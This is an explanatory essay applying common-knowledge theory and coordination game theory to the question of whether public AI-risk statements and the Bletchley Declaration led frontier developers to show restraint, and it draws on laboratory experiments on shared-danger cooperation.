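# Public statements and consensus reports on AI danger: what they made common knowledge and whether restraint followed

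## Common knowledge and the three documents

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. Scientists, executives and public figures signed it, including the heads of companies then building the most capable AI systems. According to its short preamble, people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement aimed to open up discussion and "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share the concern.

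"Common knowledge" is a technical term here, tied to a theory of how groups act. People may all see a danger and still do nothing because none of them can tell whether the others see it too. A public statement can remove that doubt. Two later documents had a related purpose: the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed in November 2023, and the International AI Safety Report, which an international team of scientists has issued since 2024. Even if these texts changed what companies and governments believed about one another, it does not follow that anyone held back as a result.

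### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

In everyday English, common knowledge is whatever most people know. Pinker (2025), in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, warned that the technical meaning is almost the opposite, since the everyday phrase so often refers to an open secret. Technically, a fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes.

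An old puzzle, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) as a story about diners eating barbecued spare ribs, shows how much the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge can matter. In a simplified version with two diners, Ann and Ben both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and promises to keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. Both already knew that at least one of them was messy, because each could see sauce on the other's face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second.

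If Ann's face had been clean, Ben would have seen no sauce, concluded from the cook's words that he was the messy one, and wiped his face at the first ring. He sat still, so Ann concludes that her face is messy too. Ben reasons the same way from Ann's sitting still. (With *k* messy diners, all of them work it out at the *k*th ring.) Without the announcement, neither would have worked it out, however often the bell rang. Ann knew that someone at the table had a messy face, but her own might have been clean, and then Ben would have seen no mess. So she did not know that Ben knew. After the announcement, she knew that he knew, that he knew she knew, and so on.

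David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and Aumann gave it a mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Chwe applied it to ceremonies, rallies and televised events in *Rational Ritual* (2001), and argued that these events serve partly to let audience members know what the others know.

Aumann's definition starts from a list of possible states of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that person cannot tell apart. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state that can be reached from the actual one through a chain of these groups, alternating between the two people. At the dinner table there are four possible states: both are messy, only Ann is, only Ben is, or neither is. Both are in fact messy. Ann cannot tell this state from the one in which only Ben is messy, and in that state Ben could not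 tell it from the one in which neither is. Two steps therefore lead from the actual state to one where "at least one of you is messy" is false, so the sentence is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. The cook's announcement makes it common knowledge by ruling out the fourth state.

Nobody thinks through an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts, so critics have asked whether real people ever have common knowledge. Lewis answered that the series is a chain of implications that follow from a public event, and that nobody has to think through each one. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this doubt in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025). He said that drivers at a traffic circle manage with a glance or two, and that models whose results flip when one message goes missing look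 too fragile to describe them. Pinker largely agreed about routine cases, where a conspicuous signal probably leads straight to action. He said people begin to think about each other's thoughts when they are unsure whether a signal got through or how the other side took it.

Rival companies and governments are often unsure in this way. A public event produces common knowledge only if the people concerned notice it, draw the same conclusion from it, and expect each other to do so. A list of names on a website meets the first condition fairly easily, but readers may draw different conclusions from it. One may take a chief executive's signature as a sign of fear, and another as publicity or a bid for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Readers then have common knowledge of the signature but not of the fear behind it. Researchers also cannot observe an endless chain of beliefs, though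 a survey can readily measure the second link, which is what one group thinks another group believes.

### The three documents

The *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but signing did not commit them to any action. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with leading academic researchers and professors from Chinese universities, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers verified the signatures by email or personal contact. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quoted the preamble at length, so its readers could see the statement's purpose as well as its text.

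The Bletchley Declaration is a document of a few pages from the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories included the governments of the United States and China, and ministers put the total at 28 governments in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ministers listed "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI" as the summit's first objective. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

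At the same summit, the UK government announced a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, the organisers explained in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In the 221-page second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues aim to give policymakers a common account of what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers can manage those risks, but make no policy recommendations.

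Governments back this report less strongly than they back the Declaration. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the United Nations nominated members of a panel that gave the writers technical feedback. The list of countries in the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. The report also carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Sending an expert to comment on drafts shows that a government thinks the subject is worth an expert's time, but perhaps little more.

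### Why developers might race toward something they fear

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration also defined the "frontier" relative to the most advanced models then in existence, so which companies qualify changes as the technology does. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were frontier developers when their heads signed the 2023 statement, and they still are.

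Developers who say AI is as dangerous as nuclear war may keep building it because they are insincere, or because they want everyone to slow down but see no point in slowing down alone. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the danger shrinks very little, while the company that stopped loses customers, researchers and influence over how the technology develops. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to stay ahead.

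Chwe describes a small case of the same problem. Two colleagues are riding home on a packed bus, separated by the crowd, when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but one cannot see whether the other heard it, so she stays on the bus and they both ride home. Even if she sees him look up, she may stay on, because he may not know that she heard.

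For developers, getting off the bus means holding back, and on this account a public acknowledgement of danger could matter a good deal. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, seems to have had a similar idea. In remarks included in Vincent's report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he said that "all parties" would have to acknowledge the risks clearly, and compared an AI arms race with a nuclear one.

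The bus passengers, though, want the same thing. Pinker distinguishes problems like theirs, where people fail only because they do not know enough about each other, from problems where each person gains by letting the other down. If a developer would prefer to race even while its rivals held back, because the lead would then be worth more, learning about their worries would not change its choice. The effect of a warning therefore depends on the payoffs, which may differ between companies.

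### What a document could make common knowledge

To call a document a source of common knowledge leaves open what the knowledge is of. There are at least five candidates:

- that a danger exists;
- how large it is;
- where it begins, meaning the level of capability at which going further becomes dangerous;
- that the others are worried;
- that the others would hold back.

People who talk about the 2023 statement easily confuse common knowledge that AI is dangerous with common knowledge that experts believe it is. In the ABC's report, Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, treated the statement as showing that it was "common knowledge" that the threats from AI are real. The organisers' preamble refers instead to how many experts take the risks seriously. A sceptic can know that Hinton and Bengio are worried and still think they are mistaken.

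The size of a risk is harder to convey than its existence. The statement compares the priority that the risk deserves with that of pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it alongside someone who put it at one in two. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates for an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. For this result to apply, people have to disclose their estimates and trust each other's reports. Signing a statement that contains no number doesn't disclose an estimate. Aumann also conceded that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily about probabilities, which he thought might count against the assumption of shared priors.

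Two developers who have not agreed on where the danger begins can agree about everything else and still each think that its own next model is safe. The Bletchley definition of the frontier does not settle this, because it covers models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", a standard that moves forward with every release. Governments can use that definition to decide which models to examine, but to coordinate developers, a threshold would have to be something like a test result that both sides recognise in advance as a reason to stop.

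A developer can also know that its rivals are worried without knowing whether they would hold back. A rival may be frightened and still expect to carry on; the heads of three frontier developers signed the 2023 statement, and their companies kept training larger models. To learn that a rival would stop, a developer needs a promise from it or a record of its having stopped before. The 2023 statement is 22 words long and contains no promise. The most useful promise would probably be a conditional commitment to hold back if named others do the same, because a developer can make one without the risk of stopping alone.

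### Restraint, and when to credit a document with it

Restraint means giving up or delaying something that a developer or a state would otherwise have done. In the mildest form, a developer adds procedures: it tests a model for dangerous abilities, tightens security, or publishes a safety framework, which is a policy naming the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A stronger form is to withhold a finished model or delay its release. The strongest is to slow or stop development itself, and only this changes how soon more capable systems arrive. A company can add many procedures without delaying development, and it may still use a model it withholds from the public to help build the next one.

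The word "otherwise" is the main reason that definition is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what a company would have done if a document had never appeared. A workable test is to credit a document with an act of restraint only if the act came later, the company cited the document or carried out something in it, and no likelier cause is known.

UK ministers told Parliament that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published AI safety policies in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, in response to a government paper on good practice. The approaching summit may well deserve credit for these policies, but the Declaration does not, because it came afterwards.

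Other cases fail because something else explains them better. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is the mildest degree of restraint, and it came after the 2023 documents, but the test results are the more direct cause. If one replies that the documents led companies to run such tests, the same three conditions apply to the decision to test. OpenAI went further in the summer of 2026, when it at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" and released it to the public only on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, attribute the initial limit to a request from the US government, which wanted time to assess what the model could do.

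An act can also pass the test without being restraint. The International AI Safety Report followed the Bletchley summit and cites the mandate it received there, and it is hard to think of a likelier cause. The report is an effect of the summit, but a report on risks does not by itself delay a model.

The test is probably too strict, since an act can fail it and still owe something to a document. The Center for AI Safety hoped to make severe risks easier to talk about, but an official who spoke more freely in 2024 because of a list of names from 2023 had no reason to cite the list. The test can also err in the other direction, because a company can cite a declaration in support of a policy it had already settled on, and outsiders may never learn that it had. Passing the test is therefore decent evidence that a document mattered, but not proof.

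## What game theory says a public warning can do

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect of a warning depends on the payoffs. Two developers each choose Race or Hold. If both hold, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the holder gets 2. If both race, each gets 4. But if either races, a catastrophe follows with probability *p*, and then each developer gets −20 instead.

A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*. The expected payoff is 2 − 22*p* for a developer that holds while its rival races, and 4 − 24*p* for each developer if both race.

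| Outcome for one developer | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, rival holds | 8.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| It holds, rival races | 0.9 | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| Both race | 2.8 | 1.6 | −2 |

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

If a developer expects its rival to hold, racing has a higher expected payoff than holding when 10 − 30*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is below 4/30, or about 0.13. If it expects its rival to race, racing has a higher expected payoff when 4 − 24*p* is more than 2 − 22*p*, which is true for every *p* below 1. The catastrophe is then equally likely whether the developer races or holds, and racing keeps it from falling behind.

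Below 0.13, then, the example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Above 0.13 it becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it does not.

In an assurance game, a developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold. Let *q* be that probability, and suppose the danger *p* is 0.25. Holding is then worth 6*q* − 3.5(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 2.5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), so holding is better once *q* passes 0.3. In general, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/(14*p* − 1), which is 0.77 when the danger is 0.15 and 0.08 when it is 0.5. A warning that persuades both developers that the danger is greater can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and beyond that point it lowers the trust they need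 in each other to hold.

People who disagree about racing often disagree about which of these games developers or states are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work.) Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and being left behind 0, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI systems or a preventive war. They also lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a big enough lead to dominate anyone.

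Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But their revised payoffs are exactly on the border of an assurance game, as the two developers' payoffs are at *p* = 4/30. A developer does equally well by racing or holding if its rival holds, and better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. Any further cut in the value of racing while the rival holds would produce an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on the exact numbers, and note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

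The two-developer example has a weak assumption of its own, that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. People who argue that someone else will build the technology anyway assume roughly the same thing. Suppose instead that one racer brings a danger of 0.25 and two racers, hurrying each other along, bring more. If the danger with two racers is above about 0.31, a developer does better to hold even if its rival races. This fairly small change removes the problem of trust, so it matters a good deal whether developers think their own racing adds to the danger.

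### What a developer thinks its rival believes

Now suppose one developer believes that *p* is 0.25 but thinks its rival believes it is 0.05. A rival with that belief would race whatever the other developer did. Racing would give it 8.5 rather than 6 if the other held back, and 2.8 rather than 0.9 if the other raced. The worried developer therefore expects its rival to race, and it races too, because racing gives it −2 and holding back alone gives it −3.5.

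If the rival also believes 0.25 and makes the same mistake about the first developer, both race. Each then has an expected payoff of −2, when it could have had 6. Neither is reckless, and each is wrong about the other, not about the danger. A public document could correct their beliefs about each other without telling either of them anything new about AI.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made a similar case when all three worked at OpenAI. They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss if others don't, little to gain from defecting while others cooperate, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. If companies judge the risks differently, the less cautious ones see less reason to cooperate, and the more cautious ones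 expect this and trust them less. They conclude that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started, and that wrongly believing others don't share the concern can do damage. They think this matters most between countries with different languages and cultures.

Greater danger favours holding on only some of the five counts. In the example, a rise in *p* shrinks the lone racer's advantage and makes a mutual race worse, which both favour holding. But it also leaves a developer that holds alone worse off, which favours racing. With these numbers, the first two effects outweigh the third.

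Even if a document closes the gap completely, it may not produce restraint. Once it is common knowledge that both developers put the danger at 0.25, both holding and both racing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither developer would gain by switching alone. Agreement about the danger establishes which game they are playing, but not which of these outcomes will follow. The developers still need a reason, such as a promise or a precedent, to expect the better one, in which both hold.

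Reassuring public news can also destroy cooperation. Suppose both developers are holding at *p* = 0.25, and a respected report then convinces everyone that the true figure is 0.10. A developer that races alone would now get 7, compared with 6 if both hold, and each knows that the other can see this. Both therefore race, which lowers each developer's expected payoff from 6 to 1.6 and raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to one in ten.

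### Why private assurances can fail

Two developers who tell each other in private that they share a worry can still fail to make it common knowledge, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In his game, only one of two players learns which of two situations they are in, and their computers pass the news back and forth in messages that occasionally get lost. Even when a long chain of "I know that you know that I know" is true, the players' situation is still very different from common knowledge.

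Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the story of two generals on separate hilltops who can defeat the enemy in the valley only if it is unprepared and they both attack. A successful attack is worth 1 to each general. A general who takes part in a failed attack loses *M*, a number much larger than 1. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger to the second. The second sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost, which happens on each trip with a small probability *ε*.

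If the second general hears nothing, he does not attack, because probably the enemy is prepared and the first general never wrote. If the first general sends a message and gets no reply, either the message or the confirmation was lost. It is slightly more likely that the message was lost, with probability 1/(2 − *ε*), because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. The first general therefore thinks it more likely than not that the second has heard nothing and will not attack, so he does not attack either.

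The second general is in the same position if his confirmation brings no reply, and the same reasoning applies to each later message in turn. However many messengers get through, whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. Neither general ever attacks, even though both may know that both know, many times over, that an attack would succeed. More reliable messengers do not help, because when no reply comes, it is still slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was.

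Sending fewer messages helps. Suppose the generals agree that the first will send one message and the second will not reply. The first general attacks after sending the message, and the second attacks if he receives it. The first general risks attacking alone with probability *ε*, which is worth it as long as *ε* is below 1/(*M* + 1). He expects no confirmation, so he learns nothing from not receiving one.

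A public announcement resembles this single message because it reaches everyone at once, nobody waits for a reply, and each person can be fairly sure that the others heard it. Many private meetings do not necessarily have the same effect. In *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the electronic mail game, Morris found that coordination can still break down among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of bilateral talks between AI companies could have this weakness, which a single summit would avoid.

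Doubt about when a message arrives can prevent coordination, just as doubt about whether it arrives can. In another version that Morris and Shin describe, every message arrives, but some take slightly longer than others and the generals' clocks do not agree. Neither general wants to attack first, so each plans to wait a little longer than the other, and no pair of plans satisfies both. For developers, a pause with a published starting date would avoid this problem, but an understanding that each will slow down when the other does might not.

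### How near to common knowledge is near enough

The generals who send one message can act, but those who confirm their confirmations cannot, even though they seem close to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a measure that explains the difference. An event is "common *p*-belief" if each person's confidence in it is *p* or higher, each is at least that confident that the others share this confidence, and so on at every further level. (This *p* is a degree of confidence, not the danger in the two-developer example.) Common 1-belief amounts to common knowledge.

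By this measure the long exchange of confirmations achieves little. Morris and Shin show that it never makes the enemy's weakness common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. A single message that arrives makes it common (1 − *ε*)-belief, which is close to certainty if messengers are reliable. Confidence has to stay high at every level, so a long series of confirmations is worth less than it seems if confidence is low at the end.

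The confidence required depends on the payoffs. The generals need *M*/(*M* + 1), which is 0.9 if the loss from a failed attack is nine times the gain from a successful one. The two developers need much less. At a danger of 0.25, they can hold back if it is common 0.3-belief that both of them put the danger that high.

Private messages would probably be enough for the two developers, because the 0.3 probability each needs is below one half. A developer that sends an assurance and hears nothing back still thinks there is nearly an even chance that it arrived. Morris and Shin give a general result for *p* below one half. If two parties start from the same prior probabilities, an event with probability 1 − *δ* is common *p*-belief with probability at least 1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), however they communicate. For *p* = 0.3, this bound is 1 − 1.75*δ*. If there was a 90 per cent chance from the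 start that both developers would be worried, there is at least an 82.5 per cent chance that their worry is common 0.3-belief.

At a danger of 0.15, a developer needs to be 77 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. Nearly even odds are not enough, so private assurances unravel as they did for the generals. In the example, the required confidence falls below one half when the danger passes about 0.19. Public events are especially valuable in a band just above 0.13, where restraint is worthwhile only for a developer that trusts its rival a good deal. They may still be needed above that band, because the general result assumes that both parties start from the same priors, which is not true of a developer that begins by believing its rival is complacent.

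Near-common knowledge also works better for choices between a few distinct options than for choices along a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting every weekend on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, but each can go to any point on the street, and they want to pick the same one. One general sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is very occasionally wrong. Each therefore moves his choice slightly towards where the other would go if the forecast were wrong, then moves it again to allow for the other's adjustment, and so on. The only stable arrangement is to go to the same spot whatever the weather, however rarely the forecast is wrong.

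Developers could run into the same difficulty if they tried to match one another's caution by degrees as the evidence of danger changed. A simple rule to stop at a stated point would be less vulnerable to small doubts. The comparison is loose, though, because developers have reasons to be careful besides matching their rivals.

### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordinating a pause in AI development is as hard as people suppose. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among those racing to build AI while warning of its dangers. Grace questions whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if these four talked it over and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and Grace thinks they could win over the other people they needed and work out the verification and policing. China's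 leader would also have to agree, and Grace asks what exactly the obstacle to that would be.

The theory supports part of the post, which consists mostly of questions. Suppose four developers have the payoffs of the example, the danger is 0.25, and one developer racing is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Each then needs a 0.3 chance that all three others will hold back. If the others decide independently, each developer must be about 67 per cent sure of each of the others. With ten developers, the figure rises to about 87 per cent. Trust is therefore easier in small groups, and four people in one room also avoid the generals' problem with messengers, because each can see the others listening.

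If a private meeting would be enough for the leaders to learn about one another's fears, they did not need a public statement, and a lack of common knowledge may not be what keeps them racing. They may prefer to race, think less of the danger than they say, or distrust people outside the room. Askell and colleagues also note that companies have to keep within antitrust law when they cooperate, even on safety research.

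### When declarations are only cheap talk

Cheap talk means statements that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Declarations about AI risk come close to this, so a sceptic can fairly object that they leave the real obstacles unchanged. Dasdan (2026) makes a version of this argument in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. If each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated, then the only equilibrium in a single round of the game is for everyone to defect. Coordination can fail this way even when everyone understands the problem. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure if certain conditions on the payoffs hold, and that enforcement would be difficult.

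Below a danger of 0.13, the objection is correct. At *p* = 0.10, a lone racer still gains 1 by breaking its word, however many declarations the two developers exchange. A penalty worth more than 1 would change this. Repeated dealings might too, because a developer that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. Both remedies require someone to detect the cheating. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round, which leaves less room for retaliation.

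The objection is weaker in an assurance game, where each player prefers restraint if it expects the others to show it. Dasdan acknowledges that rivalry between states can take this form too. So whether common knowledge could help depends largely on how developers and governments see the payoffs, which theory cannot determine.

Even in an assurance game, there is reason to distrust declarations. At *p* = 0.25, a developer that intends to race would still like its rival to hold, since it then gets 2.5 instead of −2. A developer that believes the danger is only 0.05 would like this even more, since it gets 8.5 instead of 2.8. Both therefore have a motive to say that they are worried and will hold. Signing a statement of concern is not evidence that a developer is worried if every kind of developer would sign it.

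A signature is informative whenever worried developers are more likely to sign than unworried ones, and the difference need not be large. Suppose a developer puts the danger at 0.25 and sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival does too. It races, because 20 per cent is below the 30 per cent it needs in order to hold. The rival then signs a statement that every worried developer would sign, along with half of the unworried ones. The chance that the rival is worried rises to one in three, which is enough for the first developer to hold, provided it expects a worried rival to hold too.

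An unworried company might decline to sign because admitting danger could invite regulation, alarm customers or give critics something to quote, so a signature is some evidence that a company is worried. If everyone already accepts that the danger is high, a statement can instead help each side judge which of the two stable outcomes to expect.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2001) shows how talk alone can make an arms race less likely. In its model, a state that does not want an arms race will still arm if it expects the other to, and each state thinks there is a tiny chance that the other would arm no matter what. Without communication, these doubts multiply. One state may arm because its rival might be that kind of state, or because the rival might fear that it is, and so on, until the only equilibrium is a certain arms race. If the two can talk first, and states that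 would arm no matter what are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. There is also always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

Verification matters in both games, for different reasons. In an assurance game, inspections mainly reassure each developer that its rival is holding back, and a developer that expects restraint does not want to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections make it possible to punish cheating, and without them an agreement is worth little. Askell and colleagues point out that some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason to refuse strict rules on them.

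A conditional commitment, like those in some later statements on AI, could work in either game if it were binding. Even at *p* = 0.10, a developer would lose nothing by signing a commitment to hold if, and only if, its rival signed the same commitment. If the rival signed, both would hold and get 6; if it refused, both would race and get 1.6, as they would have done anyway. But if the rival could race in secret after signing, it would get 7, and the developer that kept its word would get −0.2.

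## Laboratory experiments on shared danger and cooperation

In theory, the two generals never attack, no matter how many messages get through. But many real people will risk a joint venture after a private message, and far more will do so after a public announcement.

### A messenger or a loudspeaker

In 2014 Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published four experiments on a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the version that Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes, participants imagined that they were bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if the price was high enough. The bakers learned the day's price in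 one of four ways:

- a messenger told the baker but not the butcher;
- the messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew;
- the butcher knew that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew he had heard too;
- a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

About 10 per cent of bakers made buns when only they had heard from the messenger. Just under half did so when the messenger had told both, with or without the extra layer of knowledge, and about 90 per cent after the loudspeaker announcement. Thomas gave the Harvard Gazette (2015) similar figures of 15, 50 and 85 per cent for the experiments as a whole, which varied the payoffs and number of players.

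By the generals' reasoning, bakers should make buns only after a loudspeaker announcement. Yet nearly half of them made buns when the messenger had told both players, and an extra layer of knowledge about what the other player knew made little difference. The bakers seem to have sorted what they knew into private, shared and public, without counting layers. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019), a review by De Freitas and colleagues, concluded that people are highly sensitive to these distinctions in many social situations.

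People also sometimes mistake private knowledge for common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos of incidents such as a coffee spill and asked whether the witnesses had reason to hold a belief about each other's beliefs 18 layers deep. When the witnesses had watched in plain view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants correctly agreed. When each witness had watched from hiding, 17.5 per cent still agreed. Participants were making judgements rather than choices with money at stake, but the results suggest that some people will act on common knowledge that does not exist.

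The butcher and the baker wanted the same thing and had no reason to distrust each other. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* reports an experiment closer to the situation of wary rivals. The experimenters used a questionnaire to label each player as having high or low trust in people. When both players in a pair knew both labels, high trusters cooperated with each other 61 per cent of the time, and low trusters 22 per cent. In separate sessions without labels, the figures were 50 per cent for high trusters and 39 per cent for low trusters. The comparison across sessions is rough, but it suggests that making distrust common knowledge can reduce cooperation.

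### Groups that stand to lose together

Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced a game in which a group shares a danger. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version of the game.

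If every player contributes an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, a player can expect €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent, and €4 when it is 90 per cent. So the target is clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk, which makes that version an assurance game. Even so, only about half of the groups at 90 per cent reached the target, and everyone in the groups that failed knew the size of the danger and exactly how much money would avert it.

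In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) found that people contributed more when the required amount was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it and knew that the others knew it. They think common knowledge helps by making people more certain of what others will do.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, distinguished uncertainty about how large a loss would be from uncertainty about how much people must do to avoid it. They recruited 400 students in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, students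 made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how much they would contribute themselves.

When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten reached it. When the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought so few that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth reduced the probability only to 93 per cent. Groups that knew neither the loss nor the threshold did about as badly.

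Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone plans to buy 15 chips. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up a return of €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. The group then has only 149 chips, and the student loses €15. Even holding back all 15 chips gains only €5.25. That is less than the smallest possible loss in the version where the loss varied, so not knowing the size of the loss gives nobody a reason to hold back.

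If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 and everyone plans to buy all 20 chips to be safe, a student who holds back one expensive chip still gains €0.95. Doing so raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, at an expected cost of €0.15, so the student is better off without the chip. The same reasoning applies to every other expensive chip, which leaves the group with at most 100 cheap chips. Because 100 is the bottom of the range, the cheap chips do not reduce the chance of catastrophe, and each costs €0.10 but returns only €0.05 to its buyer. The only stable outcome is that nobody buys any chips.

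Yet contributing an expensive chip would have benefited the group, because the chip costs €1 and is worth an expected €0.20 to each of ten people, or €2 in all. Uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a single failure to contribute no longer causes the disaster by itself.

In general, an extra chip reduces a student's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, and cooperation is stable only if this reduction is at least €0.95. Cooperation therefore stops being stable when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in groups of ten.

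| Possible thresholds (chips) | Expected loss averted by one more chip | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but every group in the 140 to 160 version suffered it. The figures for a known threshold and for the widest range match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a replication.

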